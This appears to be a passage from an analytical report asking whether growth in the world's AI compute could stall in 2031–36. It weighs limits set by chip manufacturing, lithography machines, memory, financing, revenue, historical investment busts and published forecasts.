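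ASML's output was 48 EUV machines in 2025, with 60 planned for 2026 and 80 for 2027, according to Live in the Future, a website that cites a Reuters analysis. ASML could make about 90 a year in its present buildings. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the company planned to increase capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 percent in 2028. ASML's chief executive said in October that the planned supply for both years would not fully meet demand, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). The company is looking for ways to expand further and has begun building a second campus.

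ASML can't quickly expand production of its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Each machine needs about 18 almost perfect mirrors, and ASML depends on more than 10,000 suppliers. After testing a machine, ASML takes it apart, flies the parts to the customer and reassembles them, which takes many months.

AI processors are made from leading-edge wafers, which are produced with the newest manufacturing methods. Recent generations of these methods are called 5 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm, from oldest to newest. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of advanced wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the world supply of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers for chips produced in 2025 was 3.2 to 3.5 million. Customers have booked all of TSMC's 3 nm capacity through 2027, according to TechInsights' *Industry Performance (TCI Graphics)* (2026), and some are considering Samsung or Intel instead. In 2024 Epoch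 AI expected leading-edge output to grow by 5 to 20 percent a year. A new factory takes two to three years to build, and planning it and bringing it up to full output could raise the total to four or five years.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it. The HBM market grew from about $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, and all three companies have effectively sold out. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. According to Bits&Chips' *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*, SK Hynix and Micron expect memory chips in general to stay scarce until 2028 or even 2030. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the EUV machines in them.

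Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC also does most of this work. It could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* forecasts 120,000 to 140,000 by the end of 2026, with the supply shortfall narrowing from about 20 percent to 10 percent during the year. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, but it is simpler than making wafers, and TSMC has roughly doubled its packaging capacity each year.

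A handful of designers shipped AI chips equivalent to about 4.5 million H100s in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100 equivalents and Google 976,000, while AMD, Amazon and Huawei shipped far fewer. A processor takes about 16 weeks from the wafer factory to shipment, so designers can do little to raise output within a quarter.

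### Shipments compared with the 2024 forecast

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that by 2030 manufacturers could supply 100 million H100 equivalents for a single training run, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. It assumed that production would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year, and that one developer would have 10 to 40 percent of the world's AI chips and use about 80 percent of its share for training. If the run used a fifth of the world's chips, the median estimate of 100 million would imply about 500 million worldwide.

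If sales kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year in 2026, the world total would have risen from 20 million H100 equivalents at the start of the year to about 42 million by the end of September, and would pass 50 million by the end of December. Shipments of Google's chips fit this trend. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts them at 2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, about twice the figure from three quarters earlier, or growth of 2.6 times a year.

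The total would have to grow by a factor of about 1.8 a year to go from 50 million to the median forecast of 500 million by the end of 2030. It tripled in 2025, so it could still reach that forecast if growth slowed a great deal. These totals are approximate, since most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have a 90 percent interval that spans a factor of about two.

### The one-time gain from displacing phones and computers

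Part of this growth came from AI chips taking a larger share of advanced wafers, which can't continue indefinitely. The four largest US designers of AI chips used only about 12 percent of these wafers in 2025. Phones, computers and networking equipment used most of the rest. AI chips could therefore have used up to eight times as many wafers without any new factories, and their designers could afford to outbid phone makers.

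Most of the gain from shifting TSMC's 3 nm lines to AI chips has already happened. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI accounts for just under 60 percent of 3 nm output in 2026 and will account for 86 percent in 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. The memory shortage has contributed to the shift by raising memory prices, which has weakened demand for phones and freed some of their wafers.

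AI chips have more room to grow on other production lines. Patel expected Apple to take most of TSMC's 2 nm wafers in 2026 and close to half in 2027. He expected Apple's share to fall sharply after that.

By a rough calculation, AI's share of all leading-edge wafers could keep rising at its current pace only until about 2030. If sales of computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year and each wafer yields 1.35 times as much computing power each year, the rate Dean assumed, AI's use of wafers grows about 1.85-fold a year. If the total supply of wafers grows by 15 percent a year, AI's share then grows 1.6-fold a year, from 12 percent in 2025 to 19 percent in 2026, 31 percent in 2027, 50 percent in 2028 and 80 percent in 2029.

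The gain would therefore be nearly gone by the end of 2029. Patel thinks it has already ended because no capacity is left to move from phones and computers, although his own figures for Apple suggest that some remains. Memory makers have gained similarly by converting ordinary memory lines to HBM, but a wafer of HBM holds only a quarter to a third as many bits as a wafer of ordinary memory.

Either way, displacement could add little to growth in 2031–36, so AI chip production could grow only about as fast as the industry adds factories and machines.

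### Whether lithography is the tightest limit

Patel expects EUV machines to become the main bottleneck by 2028 or 2029. He works out how many machines it takes to supply one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips in a year. That gigawatt needs about 55,000 3 nm wafers, 6,000 5 nm wafers and 170,000 memory wafers. A 3 nm wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, and all the wafers together need about 2 million passes. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time, so

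machines per gigawatt = 2,000,000 / (75 × 8,760 × 0.9) = about 3.4

Chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV machines at the start of 2026 and are projected to have about 700 by the end of 2030. If all 700 made only AI chips, they could supply 200 gigawatts a year, based on a rounded figure of 3.5 machines per gigawatt of annual supply.

If yearly additions of AI capacity doubled every year from about 15 gigawatts in 2025, they would pass 200 gigawatts in 2029. They would reach the lithography limit sooner if some of the machines were still used to make chips for phones and computers. Patel's timing is therefore reasonable if demand keeps growing that fast. But 200 gigawatts a year is twice the largest yearly addition considered in the electric power calculations, so a power shortage could keep demand for chips below the lithography limit.

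Patel's figures also suggest that factory capacity could run short before lithography machines do. Making 200 gigawatts of Rubin chips would take about 12 million advanced processor wafers a year, more than three times 2025 output. At the growth rates Epoch AI assumed in 2024, output would reach only 4 to 8 million wafers in 2030, enough for 70 to 140 gigawatts if all of them went to AI. The 200 gigawatts would also need 2.8 million memory wafers a month, which the three HBM makers could supply only if each made almost a million a month and used nearly all of them for AI.

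Patel says the main obstacle to making more lithography machines is caution among suppliers. Chip suppliers have lived through several booms and busts, and each company in the chain tends to plan for a little less demand than its customers forecast. Cost is a smaller obstacle. The 3.5 machines needed to make a gigawatt of chips cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre and its chips cost about $50 billion, so buyers could pay ASML far more per machine with little effect on the total.

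Some of that caution has eased since he spoke. He predicted that even with aggressive expansion, ASML would make only slightly more than 100 machines a year by the end of the decade. Two increases of 30 percent from 60 machines would bring annual output to about 100 by 2028. Xinhua reports that some customers now want to place orders for 2029 and 2030, which makes expansion less risky for ASML. Elon Musk has proposed a large new chip factory called Terafab, and Intel has joined the project. If built, Terafab would compete with TSMC and the memory makers for ASML's machines.

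Chipmakers could also use older factories that don't need EUV. Patel thinks this could happen if computing became valuable enough, but he considers it unlikely. Older methods fit less computing power on each chip, so a model has to run on more chips, and sending data between chips is much slower than moving it within one. Nvidia made its last two generations of chips, Hopper and Blackwell, with similar methods, yet at a typical speed for running large models Blackwell performs about 20 times as well. Much of that gain comes from better connections between chips. A new design for older factories could copy some but not all of these improvements.

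### Growth in 2031–36

The plans of chipmakers and their suppliers provide a check on the long-run growth estimate from the discussion of Nesov's projection, which was 1.3 times a year from production and 1.2 times a year from better chips.

The annual growth factor of 1.2 for better chips looks reasonable, though it is lower than Dean's 1.35. Part of the past improvement came from using less precise numbers, and halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to shrink further. Going from 32 bits to 8 over ten years would add about 15 percent a year to chip speed. If Dean's rate included a gain of that size, removing it would leave about 1.17.

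The 1.3 for production is harder to support. If ASML delivered 100 EUV machines a year from 2031 to 2036, the number in use would grow from 700 to 1,300, or by about 11 percent a year. Zuhair reports in *ASML Set to Boost Chip Output 50% by 2030* that ASML also plans to raise factories' output by half with a stronger light source, which is about 10 percent a year over four years. If machines kept improving at that rate after 2030, lithography could support production growth of about 20 percent a year.

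To reach 30 percent, ASML would also have to expand its output by about 15 percent a year after 2028, to roughly 300 machines in 2036. That is half the growth rate it plans for 2027 and 2028, but ASML would have to sustain it for eight years.

From 2014 to 2023, TSMC's spending on factories and equipment grew by 15 percent a year and its wafer capacity by 8 percent, according to Epoch AI. At that ratio, increasing wafer capacity by 30 percent a year would require spending to grow by more than 50 percent a year, or about 14-fold over six years. TSMC could improve the ratio by directing its spending towards leading-edge lines, but probably not enough to make 30 percent growth easy.

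Memory makers have planned for faster growth. In 2024, one analyst firm expected HBM output to grow by 45 percent a year through 2028. Much of that growth comes from converting production lines from ordinary memory to HBM, so the forecast is weak evidence about growth after 2030.

The table shows how these rates would affect the world's total AI compute. In every row, each year's chips are 1.2 times as good as the last year's. The calculation assumes that every chip stays in use and that sales of computing power double every year until 2030, so the total at the end of 2030 is twice that year's sales.

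| Growth in AI chip production | Growth in computing power sold each year | Growth in total compute, 2031–36 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 times | 7.0 times | 1.38 times |
| 10% a year (100 EUV machines a year) | 1.32 times | 9.8 times | 1.46 times |
| 20% a year (each machine also gets 10% faster every year) | 1.44 times | 14 times | 1.55 times |
| 30% a year (ASML's output also grows 15% a year) | 1.56 times | 20 times | 1.64 times |

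Production seems most likely to grow by 10 to 20 percent a year, because that fits both the number of EUV machines and the upper part of Epoch AI's range for leading-edge wafers. Total compute would then grow by a factor of about 1.5 a year. This would be a severe slowdown from the tripling in 2025, though not a stall, and slightly below most of the range that power would allow. If chips improved by a factor of 1.35 a year instead of 1.2, even the slowest row would avoid a stall, and the fastest would reach a factor of 1.8.

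But the margin is thin. If growth in sales of computing power had already slowed to 1.5 times a year before 2031, production growth of 10 percent would multiply the total by only 6.9 over the six years, which would count as a stall. Retiring every chip sold before 2031 would also lower each total in the table by one, so 9.8 times would become 8.8. Production growth of 20 percent would avoid a stall in both cases.

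By 2031, the leading developers could already be using most of the world's AI compute, which may leave them little room to grow faster than the total. Growth would therefore stall only if chip production grew very little or a slowdown began well before 2031. Manufacturers would have little reason to stop building factories while buyers were still competing for chips, so production would probably stay flat only if demand fell or supply was interrupted.

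### Export controls and the loss of Taiwan

Export controls have changed who gets AI chips more than how many the world makes. Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024. After the US restricted those sales, US designers bought nearly all of the world's HBM supply, so the controls probably increased the computing power available to the leading developers. The US now licenses some exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that exporters must show that the sales won't reduce manufacturing capacity for US customers.

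The controls also encourage China to build its own supply chain, which could eventually add to the world's chip supply. Huawei accounted for only about 3 percent of the computing power shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Patel expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030, but not to make them in large numbers. ASML needed five to seven years to go from working machines to mass production. If China took as long, its machines would add little to supply before 2036.

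An accident at ASML would slow the industry's growth, but factories could keep using the machines they already had. Losing TSMC's factories in Taiwan would be far worse, because it would cut current production. TSMC is building factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but most of its capacity is still in Taiwan.

Patel estimated that if a conflict removed Taiwan's output, Intel and Samsung could supply perhaps 10 to 20 gigawatts of AI chips a year by the end of the decade, compared with hundreds of gigawatts otherwise. His offhand figure excludes TSMC's factories abroad, which could add to the supply if they were able to operate without Taiwan. Evacuating TSMC's engineers would save their knowledge, but rebuilding the factories elsewhere would take years. ASML might also struggle to make replacement lithography machines, because they contain chips from Taiwan.

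The existing stock of AI chips would survive but grow very slowly. Suppose the world had 100 gigawatts of AI capacity at the end of 2030 and then added 10 to 20 gigawatts a year, with each year's chips doing 20 percent more work per watt than the last. Total compute would grow by a factor of 2.2 to 3.4 over the next six years, or 1.14 to 1.23 a year. In a stall, it would grow by a factor of 7.5 over six years. Even if manufacturers outside Taiwan could supply twice Patel's higher figure of 20 gigawatts a year, compute would grow by a factor of only about 1.34 a year.

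A conflict over Taiwan is the clearest way chip manufacturing alone could stall growth in AI compute. It could happen before 2031, early enough to slow progress in the years when many forecasts of the probability of transformative AI pass ten percent.

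## Money and construction time as limits

Even if manufacturers could supply the chips and utilities the power, somebody would have to pay for them years before earning anything back.

### Nesov's spending argument

Vladimir Nesov argued in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) that AI developers would reach their spending limit around 2029. He started from the cost of the chip systems used to train frontier models, including their buildings, networking and power equipment.

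| Year | Training system | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 100,000 H100 chips | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips at OpenAI's Abilene site | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | extrapolated | about $140 billion |
| 2030 | extrapolated | about $770 billion |

The cost grew by a factor of about 2.35 a year between the first two systems, and Nesov extended that rate to get the other two figures. He thought $140 billion was borderline plausible, but $770 billion was probably impossible unless AI had by then become far more capable and commercially successful.

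When budgets stop growing, the computing power of new training systems can grow only as fast as price-performance, which improves by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Computing power had been growing by a factor of 3.55 a year, which would multiply it by about 2,000 between 2022 and 2028. At the slower rate, another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

A commenter replied that data centres would become cheaper as Nvidia's profit margins shrank. Nesov estimated that this one-time saving would shorten the 22.5 years of slow growth by only 2.8 years. If margins fell before 2029, the saving would speed up growth in this decade instead, and the slowdown afterwards would be sharper.

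The growth rate of 2.35 is easier to dispute because it comes from only two systems. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, puts the cost of a cluster for the largest training runs of 2030 at about $200 billion on current trends. Reaching that figure from Abilene's cost implies growth of about 1.7 times a year, and at that rate the cost would not reach $770 billion until 2032 or 2033.

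These sums also look more feasible than they did in 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon alone expects to make about $220 billion in capital investments in 2026, so one company could already afford Nesov's 2028 system. The $770 billion system would cost slightly more than Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest in 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the initial cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, so $770 billion would buy about 20 gigawatts, more than the 16 that Epoch AI and EPRI projected the largest training run of 2030 would need at most.

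### The lead-time argument

Writing for Epoch AI in 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued that compute growth would slow before investors ran out of money. Investors don't know what a much larger system would earn, so they will probably pay for a moderately larger one, see how its products sell, and then decide whether to continue. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

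Each of these stages also takes longer than the last, because larger projects need things that take longer to build.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
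| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The lead time rises by four to five years as investment grows from $30 million to $300 billion, which is four tenfold increases. Edelman and Ho therefore estimated that each tenfold increase adds about a year.

In 2025 OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2 times a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Edelman and Ho expected longer lead times to delay this until about 2035. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, so adding one year for each would move the date only to about 2032. Edelman and Ho got a later date by letting the delays accumulate, which makes sense if investors wait for the results of each stage before paying for the next.

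Edelman and Ho listed several reasons why the effect might be smaller:

- A developer could keep its training runs growing fivefold a year for another year or two by using more of its existing compute for training.
- Investors might not have to wait for sales if benchmarks became better at predicting what AI will earn.
- Developers could apply for permits before they had funding, and a government could pay to speed up construction.
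- Robots and AI could eventually make building faster.

They also thought lead times might grow by only four months per tenfold increase, and compared this with eight months, although their main estimate was a year. They were confident about the direction of the effect but less so about its size.

Spending has not slowed in the way expected. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023.

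Anthropic also committed to later stages of spending before earlier ones had paid off. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 times its annualised third-quarter revenue.

There are signs that construction can't keep up with demand. Microsoft cut its 2026 investment plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts in the third quarter, at a much higher price than it pays under multi-year ones. By May 2026, the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year, according to Epoch AI. Buyers would have little reason to pay so much extra if suppliers could add capacity quickly.

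Longer lead times alone would not cause a stall, however. If spending grows from $15 billion in 2025 to $1 trillion in 2035, it grows by an average factor of about 1.5 a year. With price-performance improving 1.4 times a year, compute would grow about 2.1 times a year. Growth would be slower towards the end of the decade, but a developer that rents its compute grows it faster than 1.4 times a year as long as its budget rises at all, so a stall requires budgets to stop growing.

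### Capital spending and borrowing in late 2026

The largest cloud companies' budgets are still growing quickly. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made more than $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, and raised their spending plans for the year, as Fitzgerald shows.

| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
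|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a total of $1 trillion, an increase of about 37 percent, which is roughly half the recent growth rate. If each dollar bought 1.4 times as much computing power as the year before, they would buy about 1.9 times as much computing power, compared with recent growth of 2.5 times a year in the world's AI chip sales. But early forecasts have been too low before. Analysts' average forecast of AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according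 to The Next Web (2026).

The companies can no longer pay for all of this from their own earnings. Epoch AI found that capital spending by the four companies and Oracle was growing about 70 percent a year, while their operating cash flow was growing 23 percent. On those trends, spending would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta each invested more than their operations brought in. Over the previous 12 months, the four companies had $62 billion left after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

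To cover the difference, Google's parent, Alphabet, raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon sold bonds, The Decoder reports. All five companies are turning to outside finance, including large leases, according to FactSet (2026). They are still profitable, partly because they pay for a data centre at the start but spread its cost over its working life when calculating profits.

Some shareholders have become uneasy about AI spending. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent after its third-quarter results, and Amazon's fell about 7 percent. Both companies had missed analysts' forecasts for revenue and profit, so AI spending was not the only reason for the falls. Microsoft's shares rose about 4 percent after its cloud revenue grew 48 percent.

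AI developers have fewer assets than the cloud companies, but they can also raise large sums. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic. Most of it works as follows:

1. Investors agree to lend $34.5 billion to a company created for the deal.
2. That company buys more than a gigawatt's worth of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
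3. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip company Broadcom covers most of any loss on $30 billion of the debt.

Lenders accepted 5.75 percent interest on most of the debt that Broadcom supports. They wanted 8.5 percent on the remaining $4.5 billion, which lacks that support and is repaid last. A further $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if the tenant stops paying rent.

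Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to limit frontier compute in the near term. The evidence is good for sums of this size, since lenders arranged much of the debt before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026. It is weaker for the years after 2030. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. At the price of the first deal, the chips alone would require up to $690 billion of debt, and Broadcom would find it harder to guarantee nearly all of that.

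### Whether revenue can keep pace

Lenders and shareholders will keep funding compute only if they expect AI to earn the money back. So far, revenue has grown about as fast as spending on compute. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August.

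The best figures come from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in November as part of its application to sell shares to the public. Rijo reports that third-quarter revenue was $16,956 million, compared with $11,555 million in the second quarter and $1,382 million a year earlier. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, but only after $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

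In 2025, Anthropic had expenses of about $9.7 billion and revenue of $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI, so it spent more than two dollars for every dollar of revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent only about $1.03 per dollar of revenue. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to pay for more than three years of compute at the current rate without any revenue.

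Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent from the second quarter to the third, after growing 144 percent the quarter before. Growth of 47 percent a quarter would still multiply revenue by about 4.7 in a year, slightly faster than Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing.

About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay based on use (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, but Anthropic must pay for much of its compute whether or not it needs it. Anthropic warns investors that it expects revenue growth to slow. Lower prices and discounts already reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

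Anthropic's $895.4 billion of commitments run for up to two decades, but most of the payments probably fall due in the earlier years, because it leases chips for much shorter periods. An even spread over 20 years would be about $45 billion a year, little more than Anthropic spends now. If revenue levelled off, Anthropic would have to spend less on research, because it could not easily cancel the contracts.

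Recent revenue growth may also have come from a single advance. You and Bye suggest that revenue surged in 2026 because AI coding agents became good enough for many companies at about the same time. Similarly, after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 but only about threefold in 2024. If no comparable advance follows, growth could slow once most potential customers have adopted the agents.

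The generative AI market earns nearly $200 billion a year, while AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion. Some of that spending supports other businesses, such as advertising, and the equipment will earn money for years. But if investment stayed at $1 trillion a year, annual revenue would eventually have to exceed $1 trillion to cover it. You and Bye think revenue will reach that level even without better models if OpenAI and Anthropic together pass $300 billion a year by August 2027. Present budgets therefore look sustainable if revenue triples once more, but budgets that keep growing into the 2030s need much more revenue than that.

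### The cost of growth in 2031–36

How much more depends on how fast compute grows. The table assumes that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power each year as the year before, and that world output grows 3 percent a year from $130 trillion in 2030. It starts from AI spending in 2030 of either $1 trillion, which is close to the present level, or $2 trillion.

| Compute growth per year | Increase in yearly spending, 2030–36 | Share of world output in 2036, from $1 trillion | Share of world output in 2036, from $2 trillion |
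|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | about 540 times | 350% | 700% |
| 2 times | 8.5 times | 5.5% | 11% |
| 1.6 times | 2.2 times | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| 1.4 times (a stall) | none | 0.6% | 1.3% |

If AI compute kept growing fourfold each year, it would cost more than total world output by 2035. Epoch AI similarly wrote that such growth would be possible only if AI "starts to dramatically accelerate economic growth".

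Doubling compute every year from the lower starting point would cost $8.5 trillion in 2036. That is more than 40% of the $20 trillion that Erdil estimated people earn each year from work they can do remotely. To justify the investment, AI would have to be doing a large share of that work, and many people would already call such AI transformative.

The growth in the third row is close to what power and chip production would probably allow. It would require spending to rise by about 14 percent a year, and AI's share of world output would be below 3 percent in 2036. Money is therefore unlikely to be the tightest limit if investors stay confident and spending in 2030 is near these levels. If spending kept growing 70 percent a year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $4.9 trillion in 2030, nearly 4 percent of world output. Further growth would then be much harder to pay for, and any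 decline in spending would start from a higher level.

### How railway and telecoms investment ended

Investors have paid for booms of this size before, at least in single countries. At the height of Britain's railway mania in 1847, railway construction took about 7 percent of national income. Investment by US telecoms companies peaked in 2000 at just over 1 percent of US output. AI capital spending in 2026 equals almost 1 percent of world output, or about 3 percent of US output, although not all of it is in the US. If compute doubled every year until 2036, AI spending would approach or exceed the railways' 7 percent share, but of world output rather than one country's income.

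In both booms, investment eventually fell rather than levelling off. British railway shares lost about two thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, and yearly spending on construction fell by more than half from its peak. US telecoms investment also roughly halved within three years. WorldCom and Global Crossing, which had built some of the new networks, went bankrupt in 2002. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel had lent customers money to buy their products and lost much of it. Broadcom and Google are taking a similar risk by guaranteeing payments for equipment they profit from.

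People kept using what the booms had built. Britain's railway network more than doubled in length between 1845 and 1850, and internet traffic continued to grow after 2000, partly over fibre that had been unused. AI chips would stay useful for less time. Google expects its servers and networking equipment to last about six years, and these make up around 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure. Old chips could keep working after a bust, but developers would soon have to buy new ones to maintain their computing power.

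A fall in spending like these would be enough to cause a stall. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles in 2030, so that half the stock at the end of the year is new. For the stock to grow only 1.4 times in 2031, buyers would have to add four fifths as much computing power as in 2030. Since each dollar buys 1.4 times as much as the year before, this would cost 57 percent of what they spent in 2030. A 43 percent cut in spending would therefore start a stall immediately, and flat spending after that would continue it. If spending instead stayed at its 2030 level, the stock would still grow about 12-fold over the six years to the end of 2036, compared with 7.5-fold in a stall.

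The cut in spending might come well after investors lost confidence. British railway construction peaked two years after share prices did, because shareholders had bought shares in instalments and still owed the rest. AI companies have promised much of their spending in advance. Google, for example, had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026. If contracts delayed the cut by about two years, a loss of confidence in 2029 could lead to a stall starting in 2031.

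## How likely a large enough stall is

Power and chip production would probably let the world's AI compute grow by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.8 a year after 2030, slightly too fast to count as a stall. A stall, meaning growth by a factor of 1.4 a year or less, would probably require another problem, such as a loss of investment or a war over Taiwan.

### Forecasts of compute growth after 2030

Few forecasters have published growth rates for the years after 2030, and none of those below gives a probability of a stall.

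In the September 2025 podcast episode *AI in 2040*, Sevilla and Edelman expected growth in training compute to slow from about 5 times a year to between 2.5 and 3 times. They expected the largest training run of 2030 to use about 10²⁹ FLOP, and Sevilla guessed that the largest run of 2034 might use 100 times as much. That implies growth of about 3.2 times a year, a mild slowdown. Sevilla's guess looks optimistic, because the 2034 run would draw nearly 80 gigawatts even if chips became 40 percent more efficient each year, and all the world's AI data centres may have a total of only about 100 gigawatts in 2030.

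They also thought that after 2030 either compute growth might slow radically, or automation might speed up the economy and so pay for more compute. They did not say how likely each was. In the scenario Sevilla thought most likely, AI would be able to do all mental work by 2034, but his median date was perhaps a decade later because he could see more ways for progress to slow down than to speed up.

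Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* (2022) comes closest to giving a probability. It estimated when training compute would stop doubling every six months and return to its pace before deep learning, when it doubled about every 20 months. At that slower pace, compute grows about 1.5 times a year, barely above a stall. Epoch AI gave 75 percent weight to fast growth lasting about eight more years, until 2030, 20 percent to 12 years, and 5 percent to 18.

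These scenarios differ mainly in how quickly computing gets cheaper. The cost of a computation takes 12 years to fall tenfold in the eight-year scenario and seven years in the 12-year scenario. At the recent improvement of about 1.4 times a year, it would take just under seven years. Prices have therefore followed the 12-year scenario (fast growth until 2034), which had only 20 percent of the weight.

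| Forecast | Compute growth | Slowdown or stall |
|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and Edelman | about 3.2 times a year, 2030–34 | slowdown |
| Epoch AI, 2022 projection | about 2.4 times a year, 2030–40 | slowdown |
| Epoch AI, lead-time estimate | about 2.1 times a year on average, 2025–35 | slowdown |
| Kwa's model for METR | about 1.9 times a year, 2031–36 | slowdown |
| *Compute Forecast* for Europe 2031 | about 1.7 times in 2031 | slowdown |
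| *Slowdown After 2028* | about 1.4 times a year after about 2029 | stall, unless AI is a transformative commercial success by then |

Some of these figures are for the largest training run and others for a developer's or the world's total compute, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, five of the six describe a slowdown, and Nesov's forecast of a stall applies only if AI disappoints investors.

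### The record of earlier warnings

OpenAI researchers reported in 2018 that the compute used in record-setting training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a roughly 11.5-fold increase each year. According to *On AI and Compute*, Carey and Ben Garfinkel thought this pace was unsustainable.

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, is the best-known warning that growth in training compute would become too expensive to sustain. If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest training run at the end of 2021 would have cost more than $450 million at Google's cloud prices. By June 2026, a single run would have cost more than US GDP. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, that date would move only to May 2027.

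Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years and might already have done so, since GPT-3 had fallen below it. They expected growth to slow rather than end abruptly, and researchers to rely less on compute and more on better algorithms and specialised applications.

Predictions that the 3.4-month doubling trend would end were right. If it had continued, the largest training run of mid-2025 would have been about 900 times the size of Grok 4's. But training compute still grew about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 in 2020 and Grok 4 in 2025, or 4.4 times a year. Epoch AI found the same average rate for the whole period since 2010, and its *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) found recent growth of 4 to 5 times a year. The faster trend seems to have been a burst of growth among a few record-setting models.

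Lohn and Musser's broader forecast, that developers would turn away from compute, was wrong. They thought the main obstacle to larger models was arguably the traffic between processors, and some experts doubted that developers could spread training over many more of them. But xAI trained Grok 3, released in early 2025, on about 80,000 chips, compared with 4,480 for the largest language model of 2021.

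Later warnings have a mixed record. CSET's *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI* repeated the claim that growth in the computing needs of the largest models was slowing.

| Warning | Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | The 3.4-month doubling ends and researchers rely less on compute | The doubling ended, but compute kept growing 4 to 5 times a year |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | The largest run of 2025 uses 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ |
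| Edelman, September 2025 | Growth in training compute falls to 2.5–3 times a year within two years | Unclear, because developers have disclosed little about recent runs |
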